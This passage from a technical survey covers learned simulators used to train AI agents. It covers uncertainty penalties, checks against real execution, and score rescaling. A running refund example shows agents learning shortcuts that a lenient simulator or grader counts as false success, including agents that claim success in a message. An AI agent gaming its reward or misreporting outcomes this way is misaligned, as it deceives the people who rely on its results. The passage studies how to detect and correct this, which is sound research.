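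Wen and colleagues tested this with learned simulators of games and robots. In one test, the simulator learned a maze with one room sealed off. The researchers then opened the room and scored different measures of uncertainty by the probability that a frame from the new room gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar frame. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Simulator | Spread of the prediction (entropy) | Disagreement between added predictors | Wen and colleagues' measure |
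|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| EMERALD | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Scores below 0.5 mean the measure usually rated the new room as more familiar than the old ones. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the simulators made sharp predictions about it. For DreamerV3, the researchers also tried an ensemble of models trained on the same data, which took three times the compute and scored 0.21.

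The common measures worked in some cases. Entropy did fairly well for OC-STORM, and disagreement did well for EMERALD. Wen and colleagues also designed the test to demonstrate their own method. The results still show that low uncertainty is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone has tested the measure on that simulator.

Their alternative, LucidWM, estimates how much experience supports a prediction. For each transition, the network produces an amount of evidence, S, and the doubt is:

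doubt = W / (W + S)

W is fixed. If W is 2, a transition without evidence has a doubt of 1, and a transition with S = 198 has a doubt of 0.01. Standard DreamerV3 in effect assigns a doubt of 0.01 to every transition, however unfamiliar. LucidWM's training keeps pulling S towards zero, so S stays high only where observed transitions support it.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the agent's planned actions with random ones. LucidWM's measure of doubt rose by 30–133% in four tasks with DreamerV3, while entropy rose by 2–14%. In a single pair of runs, an agent that could turn back when this measure stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

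LucidWM has not been shown to work for language-model simulators. It requires a particular kind of internal state and changes to the simulator's training, so a developer cannot add it to a finished commercial model. It may also miss leniency that comes from filtered data. If the records contain thousands of successful refunds and a filter has removed the refusals, the network has plenty of evidence for success, so its uncertainty would be low even when the real system would refuse the refund.

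### Uncertainty that fades while errors grow

Many simulators use each prediction as the starting point for the next. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects uncertainty estimates in Dreamer, a family of simulators that learn from images and predict a compressed internal state. They trained Dreamer five times on each of four simulated robot tasks and measured uncertainty by the disagreement between five added predictors.

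They then started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states. To find the true outcome, they ran the same actions in the original environment, as in a replay test. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the uncertainty started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing.

Berger and colleagues explain this as an attractor effect. The simulator drifts back towards situations that were common in its training data, where the five predictors agree, even though the real robot is somewhere else. Part of the measured error could come from converting the internal state into positions, but the same conversion was accurate when the simulator received regular real observations, so it is unlikely to explain the growth in error.

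The simulator also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the real environment. The researchers suggest this is because the common situations in the training data often had high rewards. Some of the excess may instead come from model exploitation, because the policy had trained on these simulated rewards.

Biased Dreams does not test language-model simulators either, but a similar effect is plausible in text. Suppose a simulator is about as likely to refuse a late refund as to confirm it, and the sampled response confirms it. Once that confirmation is in the conversation, a payment record is the natural continuation, so nearly every sample will show one if the agent looks up the payment. The uncertainty appears only at the step where the simulator first confirmed the refund, and a penalty computed only from the final screen will miss it.

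LucidWM addresses this by multiplying the trust in each step (roughly 1 minus its uncertainty) along the rollout, so one uncertain step lowers the trust in every step after it. On one robot task, discarding the 20% of simulated steps with the lowest accumulated trust removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when using each step's uncertainty alone. Much of this benefit may come from discarding late steps, which are usually less accurate, since ranking steps by how late they came worked about as well on three tasks.

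### Uncertainty signals for language-model agents

The results for MOPO and MOReL come from simulated robots. For agents that train with language-model simulators, the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a related problem called hallucination drift, in which the agent reaches situations that the simulator never learned about and the simulator's replies diverge from any real environment. The survey lists two kinds of remedy, storing the state in a database and restricting what the simulator may write, for example to valid web-page code. Neither is an uncertainty penalty, and the survey describes the problem as unsolved for simulators that write free text.

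RAP, which the survey also describes, uses one language model both to propose actions and to predict their results. Its planning score includes the model's confidence in the predicted state, so it favours plans with confident predictions. This resembles an uncertainty penalty, but RAP uses it to search for plans rather than to train an agent.

*DreamPhase* (Hamidi, Ye and Plataniotis) also uses uncertainty in planning. A learned simulator predicts several possible futures in compressed form. The system scores them with uncertainty taken into account, filters them through a safety gate, and turns the best one into a short written hint for the language-model agent. On WebShop, the agent needed fewer than 10 real calls per task, compared with about 40 for an earlier search method, and took about a fifth as many irreversible actions. The earlier method searched by acting in the real environment,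 so most of the reduction may come from planning in simulation rather than from the uncertainty score.

*SELAUR* (2026) uses uncertainty in training and notes that few other works do so for language-model agents. But it measures the agent's uncertainty about the words it generates, not the simulator's uncertainty about the result. For example, an agent can generate a refund request with high confidence while the simulator is uncertain whether the refund would go through. *SELAUR* also uses the agent's uncertainty partly to encourage exploration.

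Ko and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a language-model simulator's confidence is informative. Their confidence score is the probability that their simulator of machine-learning programs gives to its most likely run-or-crash label. When they sorted new programs into five groups by this score, every part of the prediction was more accurate in the higher-confidence groups.

A penalty based on such a score would catch some errors, at least for programs like those in the test. But the result is an average, so it does not show how often the simulator confidently predicts success for a program that crashes. A simulator trained mostly on successful runs might also be confident only because it has seen few failures.

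### What pessimism can catch

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, make a stronger case for uncertainty estimates. They trained a simulator on video from 200 robot and game tasks and compared three warning signs with its actual errors on about 9,000 new sequences. The signs were variation between predictions from different random seeds, instability while the simulator generated a prediction, and a mismatch after it converted the prediction to an image and back. All three rose with the error, which was concentrated in situations with little training data.

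These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, possibly because the tests differ. Hansen and Wang used new recordings of tasks the simulator was trained on, while Wen and colleagues changed the maze after training. Variation may be a good guide to ordinary gaps in the data but a poor one to a rule that was absent from training.

Hansen and Wang also had to correct for harmless variation. Scenes with a lot of movement raised all three signs, so they divided each sign by the usual amount of movement. Text needs a similar correction. If a simulator invents a food-delivery cart, each sample will contain different dishes, even when none of the samples is lenient. Comparing the full text would penalise this variety, while two false confirmations with the same wording would look certain. It makes more sense to compare only whether the simulator accepted the action and how the state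 changed.

A penalty can also be based on the distance between the agent's action and the nearest recorded real action, instead of on the simulator's confidence. Suppose the distance is 1 for late refunds, which never appear in the records, and 0 for everything else the agent does. Policy B issues a late refund in 35% of tasks, so with a penalty weight of λ it scores 0.85 − 0.35λ. Policy A overtakes it when λ exceeds about 0.14, even though the simulator accepts every late refund without variation. The policy that checks only for earlier refunds scores 1 − 0.35λ, so Policy A overtakes it only when λ exceeds about 0.57.

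It is hard to choose a distance measure that reflects the rules. A late refund may differ from an eligible one by a single date, so a general measure of text similarity could rate them as almost identical. The measure must also consider the order and the action together, because late orders and refunds are both common on their own. Wen and colleagues tested two standard distance measures in 16 combinations of simulator and task. When they replaced the planned actions with random ones, one measure rose in 12 combinations and the other in only eight.

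### The cost to valid but rare actions

Pessimism penalises unfamiliar actions whether or not they would work. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that MOReL may mark an action as unknown even when the simulator predicts it correctly, because nobody can guarantee the prediction.

Their theory shows how much this can cost. Suppose the simulator is accurate on all known actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the best real policy first needs an unknown action after T steps. The loss from using MOReL is then at most:

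2γᵀ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 7.0 for T = 10 and 0.8 for T = 30. The values of any two policies can differ by at most 20, so the guarantee is weak if the best policy needs an unfamiliar action early. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the recorded data can do much better.

In the refund example, a penalty large enough to catch false success can also discourage valid refunds. Suppose a few eligible customers paid by an unusual method, and the simulator accepts their refunds only half the time. The reward for such a refund has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the penalised reward is 0.5 − 0.5λ. When λ exceeds 1, the agent does better to escalate the request, which earns no reward. But if the simulator accepts 90% of ineligible refunds at random, λ has to exceed 1 for policy A to beat policy B, so no single weight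 solves both problems. The penalty also makes the simulator's strict error worse, because it lowers the reward for a valid action that the simulator already undervalues.

MOPO's uncertainty penalty may have made it too cautious in one of Yu and colleagues' experiments. When trained on recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, some of them from an expert, MOPO scored 23.7, while MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0. Simply copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. MOReL, which is also pessimistic, scored 108.7 on the same task, so pessimism does not necessarily lower the score.

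A pessimistic agent can still learn useful behaviour that is not in the recordings. In another test, the recordings showed a robot running, and the agent had to learn to jump while running. MOPO, with its uncertainty penalty, scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded attempt. Firefly's rule of returning an error by default leaves less room for new behaviour.

The right penalty weight is hard to find from simulated results alone. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested several weights on a simulated four-legged robot. A larger weight brought the predicted reward closer to the reward in the reference simulation, but also lowered the predicted reward. A developer who chose the weight with the highest predicted reward would therefore tend to choose a small penalty or none. Choosing the weight well requires some results from the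 real environment.

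## Whether checks against real data catch false success

An uncertainty penalty misses systematic leniency, because the simulator gives the same wrong reply every time. A real order system exposes it, since it rejects a late refund however confident the simulator is. A developer with some access to the real system can use its data in four ways:

- start simulated rollouts from real observations
- mix recorded real rollouts into the training
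- rescale simulated scores to fit real ones
- execute the attempts that the simulator rates highest and add the outcomes to the records it reads.

Only the last two compare the simulator's verdict with a real one. The first two can leave a false confirmation exactly as it was.

### Starting from real observations

In the replay tests on WebShop, GPT-4o completed 29.36% of tasks in the real shop, but only 16.51% of the action sequences it chose in the Qwen simulator worked when replayed in the real shop, a consistency ratio of 0.56. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, which they call anchoring, the ratio rose to nearly 1.

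Real search results remove one kind of lenient error, in which the simulator invents a product that the agent could never buy. They also remove the strict error that probably mattered more here, in which the results page lacks the right product. But the simulator still writes every reply after the results page, and the search results don't prevent it from accepting the purchase of a shirt in the wrong size.

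For refunds, a real order record gives the simulator the purchase date, which helps if the simulator was guessing it. But if the simulator never compares that date with the return period, its false acceptance rate stays the same.

In any case, the WebShop result provides little evidence about false success. Without anchoring, GPT-4o's success rate in simulation was 17.43%, less than one percentage point above its rate on replay, so there was little measurable excess to remove. Li and colleagues do not report the simulated success rate with anchoring, and a ratio near 1 can occur even with many hallucinated successes, as in the refund example.

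Another of their experiments takes anchoring further. The agent shops in the real WebShop, and the simulator predicts only the result of the final purchase, which the agent cannot undo. The agent buys if the simulator predicts success and otherwise keeps browsing, up to a set number of checks. All seven agents improved at every limit. GPT-4-turbo rose from 17.73% to 33.33% with up to two checks, but only to 25.60% with up to fifty. A lenient simulator can still approve a bad purchase, but the mistake affects only one task and earns no reward, because the real shop decides the outcome.

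### Mixing real rollouts into training

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter web agent in a simulator and replaces a random half of the simulated rollouts with recorded expert sessions from real or self-hosted websites. The simulator is a larger language model fine-tuned on recorded sessions to predict how each action changes the page. The reward, 0 or 1, comes from a model's own assessment of the finished rollout.

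The agent was tested on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, and on WebVoyager, which uses live websites. WebRL, one of the methods compared, learns from the agent's attempts on actual websites.

| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 38.7% |
| DynaWeb, simulator prompted but not fine-tuned | 20.9% | 28.6% |

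The last row comes from a separate comparison, in which the paper gives the full system's WebVoyager score as 35.4% instead of 38.7%. With either figure, simulator quality made a large difference. With the weaker simulator, the agent finished no better on WebVoyager than it started.

Ding and colleagues also varied the share of real rollouts. Agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to do worse than the agent they started from. Agents trained with about 40% real rollouts did much better than the starting agent, and a larger share added little. Most results in the section on real-world transfer are more favourable to purely simulated training. The researchers blame the poor performance of simulation-only training on hallucinations and errors that build up over a rollout, but they don't separate lenient errors from strict ones.

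Expert rollouts stabilise the policy because training on them keeps rewarding behaviour that works on real websites, but they do not change the reward for a false confirmation. DynaWeb samples rollouts in groups and calculates each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a group of eight rollouts handles a request for an ineligible refund. In four of them, an expert escalates the request and earns a reward of 1. In the other four, the agent issues the refund in the simulator, which accepts three (reward 1) and refuses one (reward 0). The average reward is 7/8, so each expert rollout and each false success has an advantage of +0.125. If all eight rollouts had been simulated and six accepted, each false success would have had an advantage of +0.25. Mixing in expert rollouts therefore halves the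 advantage of each false success, but that advantage is still as large as the one for a correct escalation.

The expert sessions also come from the data already used to train the agent to browse, so they contain the experts' actions and not the shortcuts the agent is now learning. DreamGym's 5,000 real steps after simulated practice differ because the real environment responds to the agent's own actions.

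DynaWeb limits errors in another way, by keeping simulated rollouts short and starting many of them from the middle of a recorded session. Rollouts of about four or five steps worked best, which the simulator's error rate helps explain. About 36% of the test steps loaded a substantially different page, and the simulator's predictions were completely wrong for about 12% of those steps, or roughly 4.3% of all test steps. If such errors are independent, about 20% of five-step rollouts and 36% of ten-step rollouts contain at least one.

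Li and colleagues found that mixing real and simulated data also helped agents that learn by imitation. They fine-tuned an agent on 1,000 successful rollouts from SciWorld, on 1,000 from its simulator, or on both sets. The simulated set worked as well as the real one, and the combination worked best, although it had twice as much data. The success labels on the simulated rollouts came from the simulator. Replaying those 1,000 rollouts in the real game before training would have removed the ones that failed there.

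### Rescaling simulated scores

WMRL, the method that fits simulated rewards to some real results, compares the simulated verdict with the real one. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) developed it for agents that write machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions. A real test can occupy a GPU for up to 20 minutes. The simulator, an untrained copy of the agent's base model, instead reads the program and predicts its result.

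The simulator's instructions are deliberately lenient. Eight checks look for problems such as missing files or wrong data types, and each has the instruction "DEFAULT TO PASS", on the grounds that failing a working program is worse than missing an error.

Yang and colleagues describe the simulated score of a rollout τ as

r̂(τ) = r(τ) + b(τ) + ξ(τ)

Here r is the real score, b is the bias that remains after averaging over many samples, and ξ is random noise. Systematic leniency is a positive b. The paper proves that training on r̂ alone can leave a gap to the best policy that grows with the square of the largest bias and that longer training does not close.

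To correct the bias, WMRL executes about 10% of the groups for real and collects pairs of simulated and real scores. It then finds the function that fits them best:

f̂ = argmin Σⱼ (f(r̂ⱼ) − rⱼ)²

The search covers only monotone functions, which never decrease. If programs with a simulated score of 0.8 really score 0.5 on average, f̂ maps 0.8 to about 0.5. WMRL leaves the scores unchanged until it has 200 pairs and refits f̂ after every 64 new ones. It also gives the executed groups more weight in training.

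The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agent with 9 billion parameters would have beaten. All final scores come from real execution. The GPU-hours cover all of training, and the paper does not list them separately for the uncorrected mixture or for rescaling alone.

| Training | MLE-Dojo | DSBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Real execution only | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
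| Simulator only | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| Simulated and real groups, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 | – |
| Same mixture, with rescaling only | 19.4 | 31.7 | – |
| Full WMRL | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

Adding real groups without a correction gained only 0.7 and 1.5 points over the simulator alone. Rescaling the simulated scores gained another 2.6 and 2.2 points. The three setups ranked in the same order for the smaller agent, which has 4 billion parameters. The same real data therefore helped more when it was also used to correct the simulated scores, although the experiment does not show how much of the corrected bias was leniency.

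### Whether rescaling can reverse a wrong ranking

WMRL's rescaling preserves the order of the simulated scores, so it can give two rollouts the same score but can't reverse their order. Whether it can correct the ranking of two policies depends on how the simulator scores their false successes.

In the refund example, every simulated success scores 1 and every failure 0. Suppose the simulator accepts 70% of ineligible refunds and the agent follows policy A in half of its tasks and policy B in the other half. The agent then succeeds in 82.5% of tasks in simulation and 65% in reality. Every simulated failure is also a real failure, so the best fit maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 0.65/0.825, or about 0.79. Policy A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.63 and policy B's from 0.85 to 0.67. The scores are less inflated, but policy B still ranks above policy A, which does better in reality.

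Now suppose the simulator scores true successes 0.9 and false ones 0.8, perhaps because its replies to bad refunds are slightly less convincing. Policy A then averages 0.72 and policy B 0.73. With enough pairs, the fit maps 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0, which changes the averages to 0.80 and 0.50 and puts policy A ahead. Rescaling can therefore correct a wrong ranking of policies if the simulator already ranks the individual rollouts correctly. If false successes score higher than true ones, for instance because they contain more self-praise, the best monotone fit assigns both the same value and policy B stays ahead.

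The proof for WMRL excludes this difficulty by assuming that the bias depends only on the real score, so that two rollouts with the same real score have the same expected simulated score. This assumption fails if the simulator always confirms a late refund and always rejects a repeated one, because both have a real score of 0 but their simulated scores are 1 and 0. Yang and colleagues also state that no monotone fit can separate score levels that the simulator has merged.

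WMRL's second defence is that a false success earns nothing in a group executed in the real environment. Comparing the two policies' average scores gives an estimate of the effect. Suppose WMRL executes one group in eight and q = 0.7. Policy A then scores 0.30 higher than policy B in the real group, while B scores 0.05 higher in each of the seven simulated groups, or 0.35 in total. With equal weights, the agent drifts towards B. At the end of its warm-up phase, WMRL gives real groups a weight of 2, which raises A's advantage in the real group to 0.60 and moves the agent towards A.

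At q = 1, the simulated groups favour B by 1.40 in total. Rescaling reduces this to about 1.01 for an agent that follows each policy half the time, but a weight of 2 is still too small to offset it. The maximum weight of 4 would be enough, because it gives 1.20. However, WMRL reaches that weight only if the measured error triples after the warm-up, which would not happen if the simulator were equally lenient from the start.

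### Executing the highest-rated proposals

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* uses real runs to change the simulator's predictions directly. Its agent proposes changes to how a small language model is trained, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The simulator, GPT-6-sol, reads 100 records of real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help. Testing every proposal in a comparable training run could take more than a million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

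The method, LM2LM, pauses training after steps 16, 40 and 64. At each pause, it executes the 31 to 38 proposals from the current agent that the simulator rates highest, and adds the measured results to the records. It executes 100 proposals in total.

Checking the highest-rated proposals is a good way to find overestimates, because overestimates push proposals up the ranking, as in the optimizer's curse. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposals are harmful but rated in the top tenth. Thirty proposals picked at random would include 1.5 of them on average, while thirty picked at random from the top tenth would include 15. The top-rated proposals are also the ones training is about to reinforce.

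For example, the simulator overrated a change to the number of tokens processed per update in a family of models called NanoChat. It gave the change a reward of +0.7 to +1.25, but the real reward was about −1.46. The first round of checks ran seven proposals with this change, and five made the model worse. The simulator then rated the change at −1.66, and the change's share of the agent's NanoChat proposals fell from a peak of 45% to 8% by step 64. In a version of the system whose records stayed fixed, the share reached 79% by the same step.

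Checking random proposals was slower. The first round of random checks included no proposals with this change, so the change's share rose to 80% before the second round brought it down.

The next table compares three ways to use 200 real runs. The gains are the average improvement on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Records available to the simulator | Average gain |
|---|---|
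| 100 initial, 100 from top-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| 100 initial, 100 from random proposals by the current agent | 10.84 |
| 200 collected before training | 14.76 |

The gap between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. One random check tested a change to the OLMo family of models that happened to help on its training task. The simulator then began to reward the change, which eventually made up 53% of the agent's proposals on new OLMo tasks, where it did harm on average. The average OLMo gain was −6.37 with random checks and 7.39 with top-rated ones. Because 29 of the 60 test cases use OLMo, this difference alone is large enough to explain the whole gap. The OLMo example also shows that a real result can mislead if the simulator generalises too far from it.

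Unlike rescaling, new records can change how the simulator ranks proposals. On the same set of proposals at step 96, the simulator ranked 46% of pairs correctly with its initial records and 61% with the updated ones.

The correction is still partial. At the steps for which the paper gives figures, 30% to 36% of the proposals that training reinforced were worse than their group's average, even with updated records. Checking only the top-rated proposals also does nothing about ratings that are too strict, because a good proposal with a low rating never gets a real run.

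### How many checks it takes

In the refund example, all simulated successes have the same score, so a developer cannot use scores to find the false ones and has to replay successes picked at random. At q = 0.7, policy B succeeds in 85% of tasks in simulation and 50% in reality, so about 41% (0.35/0.85) of its simulated successes are false.

If a share f of simulated successes is false, n random replays miss them all with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Five replays of policy B's successes miss every false one about 7% of the time (0.59⁵), and six give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 2% are false, the same chance requires about 149 replays. In general, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/f replays. If 100 replays turn up no failures, the false share could still be about 3%.

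The cost of 149 checks depends on the system. They may cost almost nothing in a test copy of an order system. In LM2LM, the 100 additional runs used 1,093 GPU-hours, or about $155 per run at the paper's prices, so 149 runs would cost roughly $23,000.

Finding one false success proves that the simulator is lenient somewhere, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, and it may not reveal which rule is missing.

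### Why the checks must be repeated

The false share depends on the policy as well as the simulator. The table shows the refund agent as training shifts it from policy A to policy B, with q fixed at 0.7.

| Tasks handled by policy B | Simulated success | False share of simulated successes | Replays for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.3% | 2.2% | 136 |
| 20% | 81.0% | 8.6% | 34 |
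| 50% | 82.5% | 21.2% | 13 |
| 100% | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6 |

A developer who replays 20 simulated successes at the first stage will find no false ones about 64% of the time. If the developer takes that result as approval for the rest of training, the share of successes that are false can grow almost twentyfold while the simulated success rate rises by less than five points. Early checks need more replays, but they catch the behavior behind false successes before training strengthens it.

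A developer can reduce the number of replays needed by checking suspicious behaviour separately. In this example, every false success comes from a rollout in which the agent never looked up the order. At every stage, 41% of the successes from such rollouts are false, so six replays are enough even when policy B handles only 5% of tasks. To use this method, the developer needs a good guess about which shortcut the agent might learn.

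LM2LM provides evidence that old checks lose their value. With only the initial records, the simulator ranked 72% of pairs of the agent's proposals correctly at step 16, but 37% at step 128, which is worse than chance. By then, 55% of the proposals it reinforced were below their group's average, up from 18%. The simulator had not changed, but the agent had moved to proposals that the records did not cover. With repeated checks, its ranking accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

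WMRL fits its rescaling to all the pairs it has collected, so old results can also dilute new ones. If 2% of 1,000 earlier simulated successes were false and 41% of the latest 200 are false, the combined estimate is 8.5%, far too low for the current agent. Giving recent pairs more weight would correct this faster but make the fit noisier.

### When the grader of the real check is lenient

A replay corrects the transitions, but a grader still has to decide whether the task succeeded. Suppose the developer replays a late refund and the real payment system rejects it. The rollout still ends with the agent's message that the customer has received the money. If the grader relies on that message, it records a success even though the refund failed, and the check misses the simulator's mistake.

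Let m be the share of false successes that the grader accepts during the check. Each replay then exposes a false success with probability f × (1 − m) instead of f. Gecko's grader passed one in eight failed attempts when it read real tool outputs. At that error rate, the developer would need seven replays for policy B instead of six. If the grader accepted 95% of false successes, the developer would need about 145 replays, and if it accepted all of them, no number of replays would expose one.

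The same mistake carries over to the corrections. With the 95% grader, rescaling would treat about 98% of policy B's simulated successes as real, so it would barely lower the score. A method meant to add real outcomes to the simulator's records would instead add false confirmations labelled as real evidence, which is worse than adding nothing.

WMRL and LM2LM largely avoid this problem because an agent cannot improve their real scores by claiming success. WMRL scores the file of predictions that the program produced, and LM2LM measures the trained model's error on held-out text. DynaWeb is more exposed because a model's self-assessment decides the reward for simulated rollouts, and the expert sessions do not test those assessments.

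A trusted record of outcomes can also correct a grader directly. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm using a model that estimated its progress from frames of each attempt. The model acted only as a grader, because the benchmark's physics simulator determined what happened. Training on the model's estimates alone raised the robot's success rate from 37.4% to 39.2%. Training on both the estimates and the environment's own record of success or failure at the end of each attempt raised it to 41.2%. For refunds, the equivalent record is the shop's payment ledger and the order data that determine whether the refund was allowed.
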